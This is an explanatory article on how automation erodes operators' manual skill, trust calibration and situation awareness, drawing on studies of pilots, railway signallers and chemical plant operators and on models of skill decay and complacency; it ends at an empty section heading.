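# How gaps in operator skill, trust and awareness build up in automated systems

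## What is left for people to do in an automated system?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. It rarely removes people altogether. Airliners on autopilot still carry pilots, refineries under computer control still have staffed control rooms, and trading firms still employ people to watch the algorithms that place their orders. These people are operators, who are responsible for supervising an automated system and acting when it fails. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, have worried since around 1980 that automation can make operators less able to do this job. An operator who seldom does the work may get worse at it, trust the system more or less than it deserves, and lose track of what it is doing. These changes are hard to notice while the automation works, because results stay good.

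### A shift in the control room

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes a chemical plant's control system as a stack of layers. Feedback loops at the bottom hold the process at its operating point. Above them, model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the plant to coordinate the loops, and above that an optimiser steers the plant towards economic targets. Every layer relies on the plant staying within the range of conditions its designers planned for. Outside that range, the automation can usually only sound an alarm or, as a last resort, trip the plant into a safe state.

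Operators are left to notice when the plant is drifting, work out why from measurements that may be incomplete or contradictory, decide whether a correction will hold, and order a controlled shutdown if it won't. Shutting down at the first sign of trouble is also risky, because process accidents are concentrated in startups and shutdowns.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, built a task of this kind into a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Nitrogen flows into the methanol tank to keep the pressure up while pumps draw the liquid out. In one scenario the automatic pressure control fails. The operator has to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow to the value in the procedure while the pumps are still running. If the pressure falls too far, air can get into the tank, and the worst outcome on the researchers' scale is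 an implosion. The researchers rated this as the easiest of their three scenarios.

Most of a shift is ordinary supervision, and the railways offer better data on it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed British signallers who work beside Automatic Route Setting, software that reads the timetable, sets a route for each train and ranks late trains by priority. The signaller checks that the right routes come up at the right time and in the right order, and steps in when they don't. The software doesn't indicate which route it will set next, so the signaller has to anticipate it from experience.

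In 24 observations of 90 minutes each, signallers spent on average 48% of their time only monitoring, 9% intervening, and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. Planning and communication took up most of the rest. Signallers rarely switch the automation off entirely and take full manual control, and when they do, it is generally during extreme disruption.

### Bainbridge's argument

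In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this division of work causes trouble. She was writing four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The retired US accident investigator Barry Strauch (2017) recalls in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that the finding that operator error had helped to cause the accident led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators from such systems. Bainbridge argued that automation could make the problems with human operators worse.

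She argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves operators the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These leftover tasks may not form a sensible job. The operator has to monitor the automation and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge's premise, which later studies of skill decay have examined, is that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An expert who has spent years watching may therefore be a novice again. Their clumsy corrections add to their workload and make faults harder to diagnose, because they can't easily tell whether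 an odd response comes from the plant or from their own last action. They also have to take over when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

Operators' knowledge of the process also depends on practice. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching without practical exercises has little lasting effect. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

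Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from a failed controller doesn't have time to do this, and has to act on minimal information.

Monitoring, the other duty, is harder than it sounds. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log does not ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even a fully attentive operator would face what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes these decisions faster and on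 more information than a person can, so the operator cannot check them step by step in real time. At best, the operator can judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate to begin with, it is unclear what that judgement is worth.

She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

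Her paper is mostly argument, with little data of its own, and some of its claims are more secure than others. The picture of an operator staring at a display on which nothing happens fits some control rooms badly. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth describes a field study at two Canadian nuclear plants in which monitoring during normal operation looked more like problem-solving than a vigilance task. Operators adjusted their displays to remove meaningless changes and make the important ones stand out. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* attributes the difficulty to having to pick out the relevant findings from a constantly noisy background. The signallers whom Balfe and colleagues observed did not drift away from their work either, and none left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

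But these jobs give the operator plenty to do. Bainbridge herself noted that frequent alarms give operators experience of controlling the process and thinking about it. Her argument is strongest where the automation seldom needs help, and more plants are moving in that direction. An AI system has continuously run a crude distillation unit at a Japanese refinery since January 2024, according to the refinery's owner, ENEOS (2024). The system watches 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at once, work that used to require operators with years of experience. In *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the company cites the declining number of such operators as background to the project.

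Alhazmi went further and gave the abnormal situations themselves to a general-purpose reasoning model. In a simulated plant, the model stayed within all safety limits in all 39 runs, while basic control alone tripped the plant in 15. The model identified the cause in all 15 of those. Alhazmi did not compare it with human operators. In the dangerous runs, switching on protective functions that engineers had already built was enough to save the plant, and a scripted table of rules kept it running just as well, though it rarely identified the cause. The experiment does not show whether the model could handle a fault for which nobody has prepared a remedy. If plants adopt such systems, their operators will still face faults of that kind, with even less practice.

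### Three gaps, and two ways of failing to check

Bainbridge's argument runs together several things that can go wrong with an operator, and it helps to pull them apart.

A **skill gap** is the difference between how well an operator would have to perform a task unaided if the automation failed and how well they can perform it. For example, an operator has a skill gap if the methanol tank will be lost unless they steady the nitrogen flow within five minutes, and they now need ten. Because the gap is measured against what the task demands, an operator can be much less skilled than they once were and still have no gap.

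A **trust-calibration gap** is a mismatch between how much an operator trusts a system and how reliable it is for the task at hand. A signaller trusts route-setting software too much if, after seeing it do well on hundreds of ordinary days, they leave it alone in a disruption that it handles badly. A colleague who keeps overriding correct routes trusts it too little. The resulting behaviours are usually called over-reliance (accepting a system's output when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). Operators can't rely on knowledge alone. As the review *Trust in automation* (2004) points out, trust guides reliance when complexity and unanticipated situations make a complete understanding of the system impractical.

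**Situation awareness** means knowing the current state of a system, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. An operator may see that a tank's pressure is normal but miss that the controller has been opening the nitrogen valve further and further to keep it normal, and that the valve will soon be unable to open any more. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

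Two further terms, often used interchangeably, describe how operators fail to check. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. It concerns where operators direct their attention, and it can last for years without leading to an error. Automation bias is missing problems that an advisory or warning aid does not flag, or following the aid's wrong advice against other evidence. A control-room operator is complacent if they stop looking at the tank display because the controller has always worked. If they see the pressure falling but still accept a diagnostic program's report that there is no fault, they show automation bias.

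Complacency and automation bias are harder to tell apart when an aid stays silent and the operator misses the problem, since too little monitoring may well be the reason. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, distinguishes them by the type of failure, so that wrong advice triggers automation bias and missing advice reveals complacency. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both. It found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It also found that both problems affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

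That is one reason why an operator can have one gap without the others. Another is that the gaps form on different timescales. A skilled manual operator who enters the control room during an emergency will lack awareness of the situation for some minutes. A recruit may follow every change in the tank pressure and know exactly which conditions the controller can't handle, yet never have set the valve by hand. Too little trust can even protect skill. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual, which gave them practice. The gaps therefore need different remedies. Hours in a simulator may restore a skill without correcting misplaced trust in the software.

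### When a gap counts as accumulated

After almost any accident, investigators can find something that an operator did not know or did badly. That alone says little about what automation did to the operator beforehand. An accumulated gap has to pass four tests:

1. It existed before the failure.
2. It grew or persisted because nobody repaired it.
3. Someone could have known of it.
4. It contributed to the outcome.

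Suppose the methanol tank implodes after an operator mishandles the nitrogen valve. The operator had not set the valve by hand for three years, had mishandled it in a drill the previous spring, and had not practiced since. If a competent operator would have saved the tank, the gap passes all four tests. If instead the display had frozen a minute before the alarm, the operator would have lost awareness during the failure itself, so no gap would have built up beforehand. If the valve had jammed, the operator's skills might have been just as rusty, but even the best operator in the company would have lost the tank.

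The test of whether someone could have known is the most vulnerable to hindsight, because nearly everything looks knowable after an accident. It requires evidence from before the event, such as a drill result, a training record, a near miss or a complaint, but nobody needs to have drawn the right conclusion at the time. The later sections on industrial accidents and trading failures apply these tests to each case.

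An accumulated gap resembles what software engineers call technical debt, the extra work that a shortcut creates later. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes an "automation debt" warning based on this idea. Unlike a financial debt, however, the gap isn't recorded anywhere, so an organisation that has skipped years of manual practice can't look up how much skill its operators have lost. Some lost skills also don't need to be restored, because they are obsolete. A refinery that has scrapped its old pneumatic controllers loses nothing when its operators forget how to tune them.

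## How does skill fade when automation does the work?

It helps to think of an operator's skill as a stock that drains through disuse and that practice refills. In its simplest form,

$$y_{\text{next}} = q \cdot y + u$$

where *y* is an operator's skill at a task today, *q* is the share of it that survives until the next period, and *u* is what practice and training add in the meantime. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, apply the same accounting to people who check the work of automated systems. In one of their examples, 10% of the skill disappears each period.

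If an operator loses 10% of their skill each period, *q* is 0.9. If automation takes over the task completely and nobody arranges practice, *u* is zero. An operator who starts at 100 then has 90 after one period, 81 after two and 53 after six. Skill halves in about 6.6 periods (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9). The 10% rate is only illustrative, and a period could be a week or a year. Estimating *q* for real operators requires repeated test scores.

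With some practice, skill settles at *u*/(1 − *q*), the level where gains balance losses. The operator who starts at 100 needs practice worth 10 points per period to stay there. If the employer halves the practice, skill falls gradually towards 50 and is still about 77 after six periods, so a cut in practice can look harmless for quite a while.

Retraining also takes time to work. Gan and Gan calculate that if new training takes four periods to have any effect, operators have to start with 1.37 times the skill the task demands, because their skill shrinks by a tenth three times before the training takes effect (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37).

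The equation treats skill as a single quantity that always fades at the same proportional rate. Real skills are messier than that.

### What happens to skills that people stop using

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled experiments that tested people at the end of training and again after a gap without practice. The researchers sifted through about 3,600 references and, after dropping 11 outliers, had 178 independent results covering 8,719 people. They expressed the change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores differ. Someone in the middle of the group who drops by one standard deviation ends up at about the 16th percentile of the group's earlier scores.

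On average, people lost 0.95 standard deviations. The losses varied with the length of the gap:

| Gap without practice | Results pooled | Average change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
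| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Skill loss did not increase steadily with time in these studies. People tested after one to three months had lost less than people tested within a week, presumably because the studies used different tasks. Arthur and colleagues' summary gives a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, but their results table gives 1.27, based on three results. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, pooled 111 results and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relation to the length of the gap before testing.

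Performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and by 0.75 on physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 standard deviation and speed by 0.32. These comparisons combine results from people who waited different lengths of time before the second test, which may explain some of the differences. Laboratory studies produced 88% of the results.

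Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis on studies from the same era, but only for skills with a substantial physical component. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations within the first week, compared with about one standard deviation in the older analysis. Tatel suspects that artificial tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, explain much of that larger loss.

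Tatel then added the newer literature, much of it from medicine. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 457 reports. Without regular use, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations per month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. If a period is a month, the accuracy figure is very close to *q* = 0.9, and the speed figure implies a *q* of about 0.95.

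Tatel's straight line and the equation stay within about five percentage points of each other for the first nine months. They then diverge because the line falls steadily, while the equation's curve flattens out. At 15 months, the equation predicts that 21% of the gains in accuracy remain, and Tatel's line predicts 5%. Curved functions fit the accuracy data better than a straight line, but Tatel rejected them because they showed skill improving again at some point during disuse, which makes no theoretical sense. Only 14 of the 493 gaps that Tatel analysed were longer than a year, so the data can't show whether the line or the equation is closer to the truth.

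Two of Tatel's comparisons are especially relevant to operators. Accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the task during the gap. The second result is what one would expect if even a little practice adds to skill.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Most of these experiments tested people who had learned something and then stopped practicing it. Operators of automated systems differ because they may have decades of experience and still watch the work being done. Among these operators, researchers have tested airline pilots most directly.

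In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot but kept the flight director on, a display that indicates which control movements to make. Only two at least sometimes switched off both. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight management computer, which normally keeps track of the route.

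The pilots could still handle the aircraft. When they flew the arrival by hand using basic instruments, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. The level of automation made no statistically significant difference during the arrival.

The pilots had far more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the flight management computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it. But four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, and seven misplaced the point where they should have abandoned the approach. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the approach. Only one pilot made none of these errors. Since nearly all of them could work the equipment, their difficulty was in keeping track of where they were and what came next.

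Casner and colleagues also switched off the warnings that report instrument failures and then falsified the instruments. When every airspeed indicator was falsified, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 of them followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Those who reported practising puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others.

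The more often pilots' thoughts strayed from the flight, the more navigation errors they made (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that the pilots whose thoughts strayed most have stopped following the flight when the computer navigates, and so miss the practice they would get from watching closely. If so, *u* depends on how attentively people supervise as well as on how often they take over. But this is one correlation from 16 pilots, and easily distracted people may navigate badly whatever their history with automation.

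The bigger limitation is that each pilot took the test only once. All 16 said they had trained extensively in beacon navigation, but without earlier scores to compare, some of the weaknesses may be long-standing. Casner and colleagues started from a 1971 experiment that did have a baseline. In it, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Arthur and colleagues found the same pattern across many other tasks, so there is a fairly good case that cognitive skills fade before hand-eye skills. Bainbridge's example of the expert whose control movements have become clumsy may therefore not be the most typical one.

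Handling does suffer somewhat, though, and recent practice seems to matter more than a long career. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had 66 airline pilots fly a Boeing 737 simulator on one engine, with the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle unavailable. Total flying hours did not predict any aspect of their performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily on the approach (a correlation of −0.44 with airspeed variability, after controlling for total hours). The 66 pilots had flown three such approaches on average, and some had flown none.

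A correlation of that size accounts for about a fifth of the variation between pilots, and part of it may arise because pilots who are good at flying by hand choose to do it more. Ebbatson points out that pilots differ in how willing they are to disconnect the automation.

Comparing long-haul with short-haul crews avoids some of this problem, because long-haul pilots make few landings even if they like flying by hand. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous 30 days, and the long-haul pilots two to four. In the test, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, and the pilots had to fly an approach to Munich by hand in gusty wind and low cloud. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted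 performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

The two groups also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar acknowledge in *Stirring the Pot* (2018), a follow-up on the same pilots, that this could have affected the comparison, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. They also found that 78% of short-haul pilots kept correcting small errors on the vertical path, compared with 57% of long-haul pilots. Leaving a small error uncorrected saves effort, so some of the long-haul pilots' larger deviations may reflect habit more than lost ability. Both fleets were highly automated, and the long-haul pilots lacked practice largely because they made fewer flights, so the study is better evidence of the effects of too little practice than of the effects of automation itself.

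Newer research has not filled these gaps. Gan and Gan reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and still relied on the studies by Casner, Ebbatson, Haslbeck and their colleagues for pilots' skills. They concluded that none of the evidence isolates how a change in practice affects later unaided performance.

### Lost, never learned, or slow to return

People use "deskilling" to mean at least three things: losing a skill, never acquiring it, and needing time to warm up after a break. The three are easy to confuse in a single test.

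Imagine three operators at the methanol plant who each take ten minutes to steady the nitrogen flow in a drill, when the tank can withstand only five. Anna could do it in four minutes before the plant automated the job, but she doesn't regain that speed after several attempts. Ben joined after the automation and has never been any faster. Carla takes ten minutes on her first attempt and four on her third. The drill record shows ten minutes for all three, but Anna needs retraining, Ben needs the training that his older colleagues got from doing the job, and Carla may need only a short session every few months.

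To tell these cases apart, researchers must test the same people without the automation more than once, starting before the automation arrives. The early score distinguishes Anna from Ben. Several attempts at each later session distinguish Anna from Carla, if the researchers report the first attempt separately. Tatel warns that retests often mix up what people retained with what they relearn during the test. Averaging several attempts would make Carla look better prepared than she is.

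The study also needs a comparison group that keeps practising, ideally chosen at random. Otherwise a decline could come from ageing, a harder test or a change in the job. Ben's case needs a separate study because new recruits have no earlier skill to lose. That study would follow recruits who learn with the automation and recruits who learn without it. The same distinction matters for doctors and programmers who work with AI, since only some of them learned the job before the tools arrived.

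The recent studies of pilots don't meet these requirements because Casner, Ebbatson and Haslbeck and their colleagues all compared pilots or tasks at one point in time. The 1971 experiment did retest the same pilots, but it had them stop flying altogether, whereas pilots who use automation keep flying. Gan and Gan propose a study that would link records of people's daily work to repeated tests of their unaided performance.

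For a control room operator, a slow start can be as bad as a lost skill. Succeeding on the third attempt is of little use if a tank implodes during the first. Bainbridge noted that an operator who takes over from failed automation gets no time to warm up.

### From disuse to danger

Operators who no longer practise a task are not necessarily dangerous. Concluding that they are requires several further assumptions, each of which could be false.

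Casner and colleagues found that hand-flying skill holds up well, but they caution that their pilots had learned it thoroughly before automation took over most of the work. If airlines cut back on that early training, the next generation may not keep the skill as well, and results from today's captains won't reveal the problem.

For there to be a skill gap, the faded skill must also fall short of what the task demands. In Ebbatson's thesis, 77% of the pilots thought that automation had made their manual flying worse, yet examiners rated 78% as flying a difficult approach with one engine to the standard the airline wanted. Many pilots may well have been rustier than they once were without having a skill gap. The examiners rated the other 22% as weaker but tolerable. These pilots had all passed a licence check just before the experiment, so passing the check did not guarantee the standard the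 airline wanted. The pilots in the experiment also knew beforehand which systems would be out of action, which they would not know in a real failure.

The test with false airspeed readings gives the strongest evidence of danger in these studies, because a stall can destroy an aircraft. But nobody gave the same test to pilots who had spent their careers in less automated cockpits. Contradictory instrument readings may be hard for any pilot to sort out, regardless of experience with automation.

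Working with automation may also build skills that a test of manual flying doesn't measure. The signallers whom Balfe and colleagues observed, for example, had learned to anticipate their route-setting software. Neither Ebbatson nor Haslbeck and colleagues tested how well their pilots managed the automation, so their results can't show whether the pilots had gained skills of this kind. Casner and colleagues found only a hint that managing automation is a separate skill. On the arrival, pilots missed 11 of 48 assigned speeds when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Casner and colleagues suggested that the cause could be the automatic throttle itself, or pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot is off.

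Weak manual skill can contribute to an accident even when nothing is wrong with the aircraft. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in England. The crew decided to fly the approach by hand because the weather was mild, as pilots are supposed to do to stay in practice. They forgot to select a mode on the flight computer, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly too high. They noticed with enough distance left to recover, switched the flight director off and continued on basic instruments. But the aircraft swung about on the approach and lost too much speed, then landed hard and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators judged the pilot's manual flying inadequate and a significant factor in the accident. Showing that automation had eroded the pilot's skill would require a record of how well the pilot flew before.

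## How does trust drift away from what a system can do?

Operators lose skill when they don't practise, but even conscientious operators can come to trust a system too much or too little. They learn how much to trust it mostly by watching it work. A system that almost always works gives them few failures to learn from, and they may miss some of those.

### What trust rests on

John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but still run the process by hand because there is no time to switch the controller on.

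Lee and See argue that people base their trust in a system on information about its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for and whether people are using it for that. An operator at the methanol plant might trust the automatic pressure control because it has held the pressure for a year, because they understand how it sets the nitrogen flow, or because the vendor designed it for tanks like this one.

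People also judge one aspect of a system by what they know of another. An operator who has seen a year of steady pressure may conclude that the controller's method is sound, although the year may not have included the conditions in which it fails. People can also trust a system before it has a track record. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read what the automation was for started with high trust in its purpose.

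Lee and See distinguish several ways trust can fail to match a system's capabilities. Calibration is how closely the level of trust corresponds to what the system can do. Resolution is how much trust differs between better and worse systems. An operator's trust has poor resolution if they trust a controller that fails once in 200 uses almost as much as one that fails once in 2,000.

Specificity is how closely trust matches what a particular part of the system can do (functional specificity) or what the system can do at a particular moment (temporal specificity). Without it, an operator's trust can match the system's average reliability but still be wrong when it matters. Suppose a controller works 99.9% of the time in normal operation but only half the time during startups, which make up 2% of its work. Overall, it works about 99% of the time. An operator whose trust is based on that average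 will trust the controller far too much during every startup.

People can be quite good at telling one part of a system from another. In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. People seem to find it harder to keep up with changes over time.

When people's trust in automation doesn't match what it can do, they may misuse or disuse it, terms Parasuraman and Riley defined in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that could have helped, as when operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers.

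### How a good record can mislead

Suppose the pressure control at the methanol plant has handled 1,000 transfers without a failure. If its true failure rate were 3 in 1,000, a run like this would have only about a 5% chance of happening (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 1,000. Say the true rate is 1 in 2,000. The operator trusts the controller, and its record justifies that trust.

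Then the vendor updates the software, and the failure rate rises tenfold to 1 in 200. The next 100 transfers still have about a 61% chance of passing without a failure (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). If they do, an operator who adds them to the old record has 1,100 transfers without a failure, and the upper bound drops to 2.7 in 1,000. The operator is now more confident in the controller, even though its actual failure rate of 5 in 1,000 is nearly twice that bound.

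The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the failure rate has stayed the same. An operator who counted only the 100 transfers since the update would get an upper bound of about 3 in 100, which is a good reason to watch closely. But to start a new count, they have to know that something relevant has changed.

The example so far assumes that the operator notices every failure. Real operators miss some, especially if the controller recovers by itself or the consequences appear on someone else's shift. If this operator notices one failure in five, the updated controller appears to fail once in 1,000 transfers. That is well within the bound they worked out before the update, so even a failure they notice may not worry them.

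| Transfers since the update | Chance that no failure has occurred | Chance that the operator has noticed none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 90% |
| 300 | 22% | 74% |
| 600 | 5% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 37% |

These figures assume that failures are independent and that the operator keeps noticing the same share of them. The second assumption is probably too generous. Lee and See point out that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even if it occasionally fails. If the operator relaxes and notices only one failure in ten, the controller appears to fail once in 2,000 transfers. That was its true rate before the update, so an operator who used to notice every failure would see no change.

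Even when people see the faults, their trust takes time to adjust. A fault has its largest effect on trust immediately, and a smaller effect continues for some time. Lee and See report that in one set of experiments, an equation with this lag accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on automation. The lag protects operators from overreacting to a single fault, but it also delays their adjustment when the system has really changed.

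Making a system more reliable doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* describes a self-driving car. If the car makes the right decision 99% of the time, the driver has to grab the wheel every day and stays alert. If it is always right, the driver can safely relax. At 99.99%, the driver has to step in on only one day in 100, and watching the road feels pointless on the other 99.

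The better car can be more dangerous if its driver loses enough attention. A car that is right 99.99% of the time makes a hundredth as many errors as one that is right 99% of the time, so it causes more crashes only if its driver is more than 100 times as likely to miss each error. That could happen if the driver of the worse car misses one error in 1,000 and the driver of the better car misses half. It can't happen if the driver of the worse car already misses one in 20, because even a driver who misses every error is only 20 times as likely to miss each one.

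### Missed failures in a flight simulation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. They ran two experiments in which a total of 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), details what appears to be the first experiment, which involved 24 of the participants.

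The participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, and watched four gauges for readings that drifted out of range. Software was supposed to detect and correct each gauge malfunction, but it sometimes failed to, and the participant then had ten seconds to press the right key. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes.

For half of the participants, the software's reliability stayed the same, and it caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions. For the others, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

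Participants whose software varied soon caught more than 80% of the failures. Those whose software was constant caught far fewer, and the difference grew over the two hours of the experiment. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off, so participants had to spot every malfunction themselves. The constant group improved but never caught up. Both groups had been good at spotting malfunctions when they practised without the software, so ability doesn't explain the difference.

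The participants in the 1993 paper detected failures poorly only when they had other tasks to do at the same time. When they had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the software's reliability varied.

It is less clear that misplaced trust caused the missed failures. Among participants with constant software, those whose software missed 7 malfunctions in 16 did not differ significantly from those whose software missed 2. The first group is unlikely to have had much faith in software that missed almost half of the malfunctions. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that the constancy itself would be the problem. They reasoned that people who repeatedly see the same behaviour form an early impression and stop revising it, whereas changes keep them open-minded. An early impression that watching the gauges is somebody else's job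 could lead people to miss failures, just as trust could.

The experiment is also limited evidence of gradual drift, because the constant group's detection rate was low from early on and stayed low. The difference between the groups grew because the other group improved. Complacency can therefore appear within minutes, but a two-hour laboratory experiment can't show what happens to an operator over several years.

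Real automation is far more reliable than the software in this experiment, and real operators have more experience than its participants. Lee and See report that a later experiment with highly experienced pilots and another with infrequent faults produced the same findings.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a test meant to measure how prone they were to complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, those who scored as more complacent detected 53.4% of the failures, and those who scored as less complacent detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using. The result should discourage anyone from screening operators with a questionnaire. A later section covers measures based on what people accept and reject, which don't require guessing from personality.

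The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, combined such findings with research on decision aids. It found that experts are prone to both complacency and automation bias, and that instructions don't prevent automation bias. It also found that automation bias can affect decisions by teams, so having a second person check the first may not prevent it.

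The flight simulation suggests why a warning achieves so little. The participants knew that the software could fail and that they were responsible for catching its failures. But they still didn't know when to look, and the joystick and the fuel needed their constant attention. If complacency and automation bias depend largely on attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, correcting an operator's beliefs about the system may leave much of the problem in place.

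### Alarms that people learn to ignore

Trust can also end up too low, often because of false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to alarms whose designers did not consider how rare the dangerous condition is.

Suppose an alarm at the methanol plant detects 99% of dangerous pressure drops and goes off by mistake in only 1% of the checks it makes when the pressure is fine. If only one check in 10,000 coincides with a dangerous drop, a million checks will include 100 drops. The alarm will detect 99 of them and go off by mistake about 10,000 times, so only about one alarm in 100 will be real.

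An operator is right to conclude that this alarm is usually false, but ignoring it may still be a mistake, since a one-in-100 chance of losing the tank can easily justify checking the pressure gauge. The operator's trust becomes miscalibrated if they distrust a better alarm on the same panel just as much, or keep ignoring this one after an engineer has fixed it.

In an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller that Lee and See describe, people tended to respond to warnings more slowly when some were false. Gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the delay, although the alarms had not improved. Colleagues' comments about a system can therefore move trust towards its real capabilities or away from them. Later sections describe the alerts at Citigroup and the fatigue of people who have to approve an AI agent's actions one by one.

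Low trust is especially persistent when a system acts on the process directly. An operator who switches off an automatic pump controller gets no further evidence of how well it would have done, whereas one who ignores an alarm still hears it and has some chance of noticing that it has improved. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust did not fully recover in an experiment where a controller became more reliable.

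First impressions can have lasting effects. If two operators differ slightly in how much they trust a new controller, one may switch it on, see it work and trust it more, while the other may stick to manual control and learn nothing about it. People who start with an unreliable system also trust it less after it has improved, and people who expect perfection may abandon a useful system when they see it make mistakes.

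The type of error also affects trust. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error. This is often sensible, because an operator can compensate for a constant error, such as a controller that always sets the flow 10% too high.

People judge their own ability less reliably. In one experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation based on the participants' own behaviour, which performed exactly as well as they did. An operator may therefore reject a system that deserves their trust because they overrate their own ability.

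### When rare checking is the right choice

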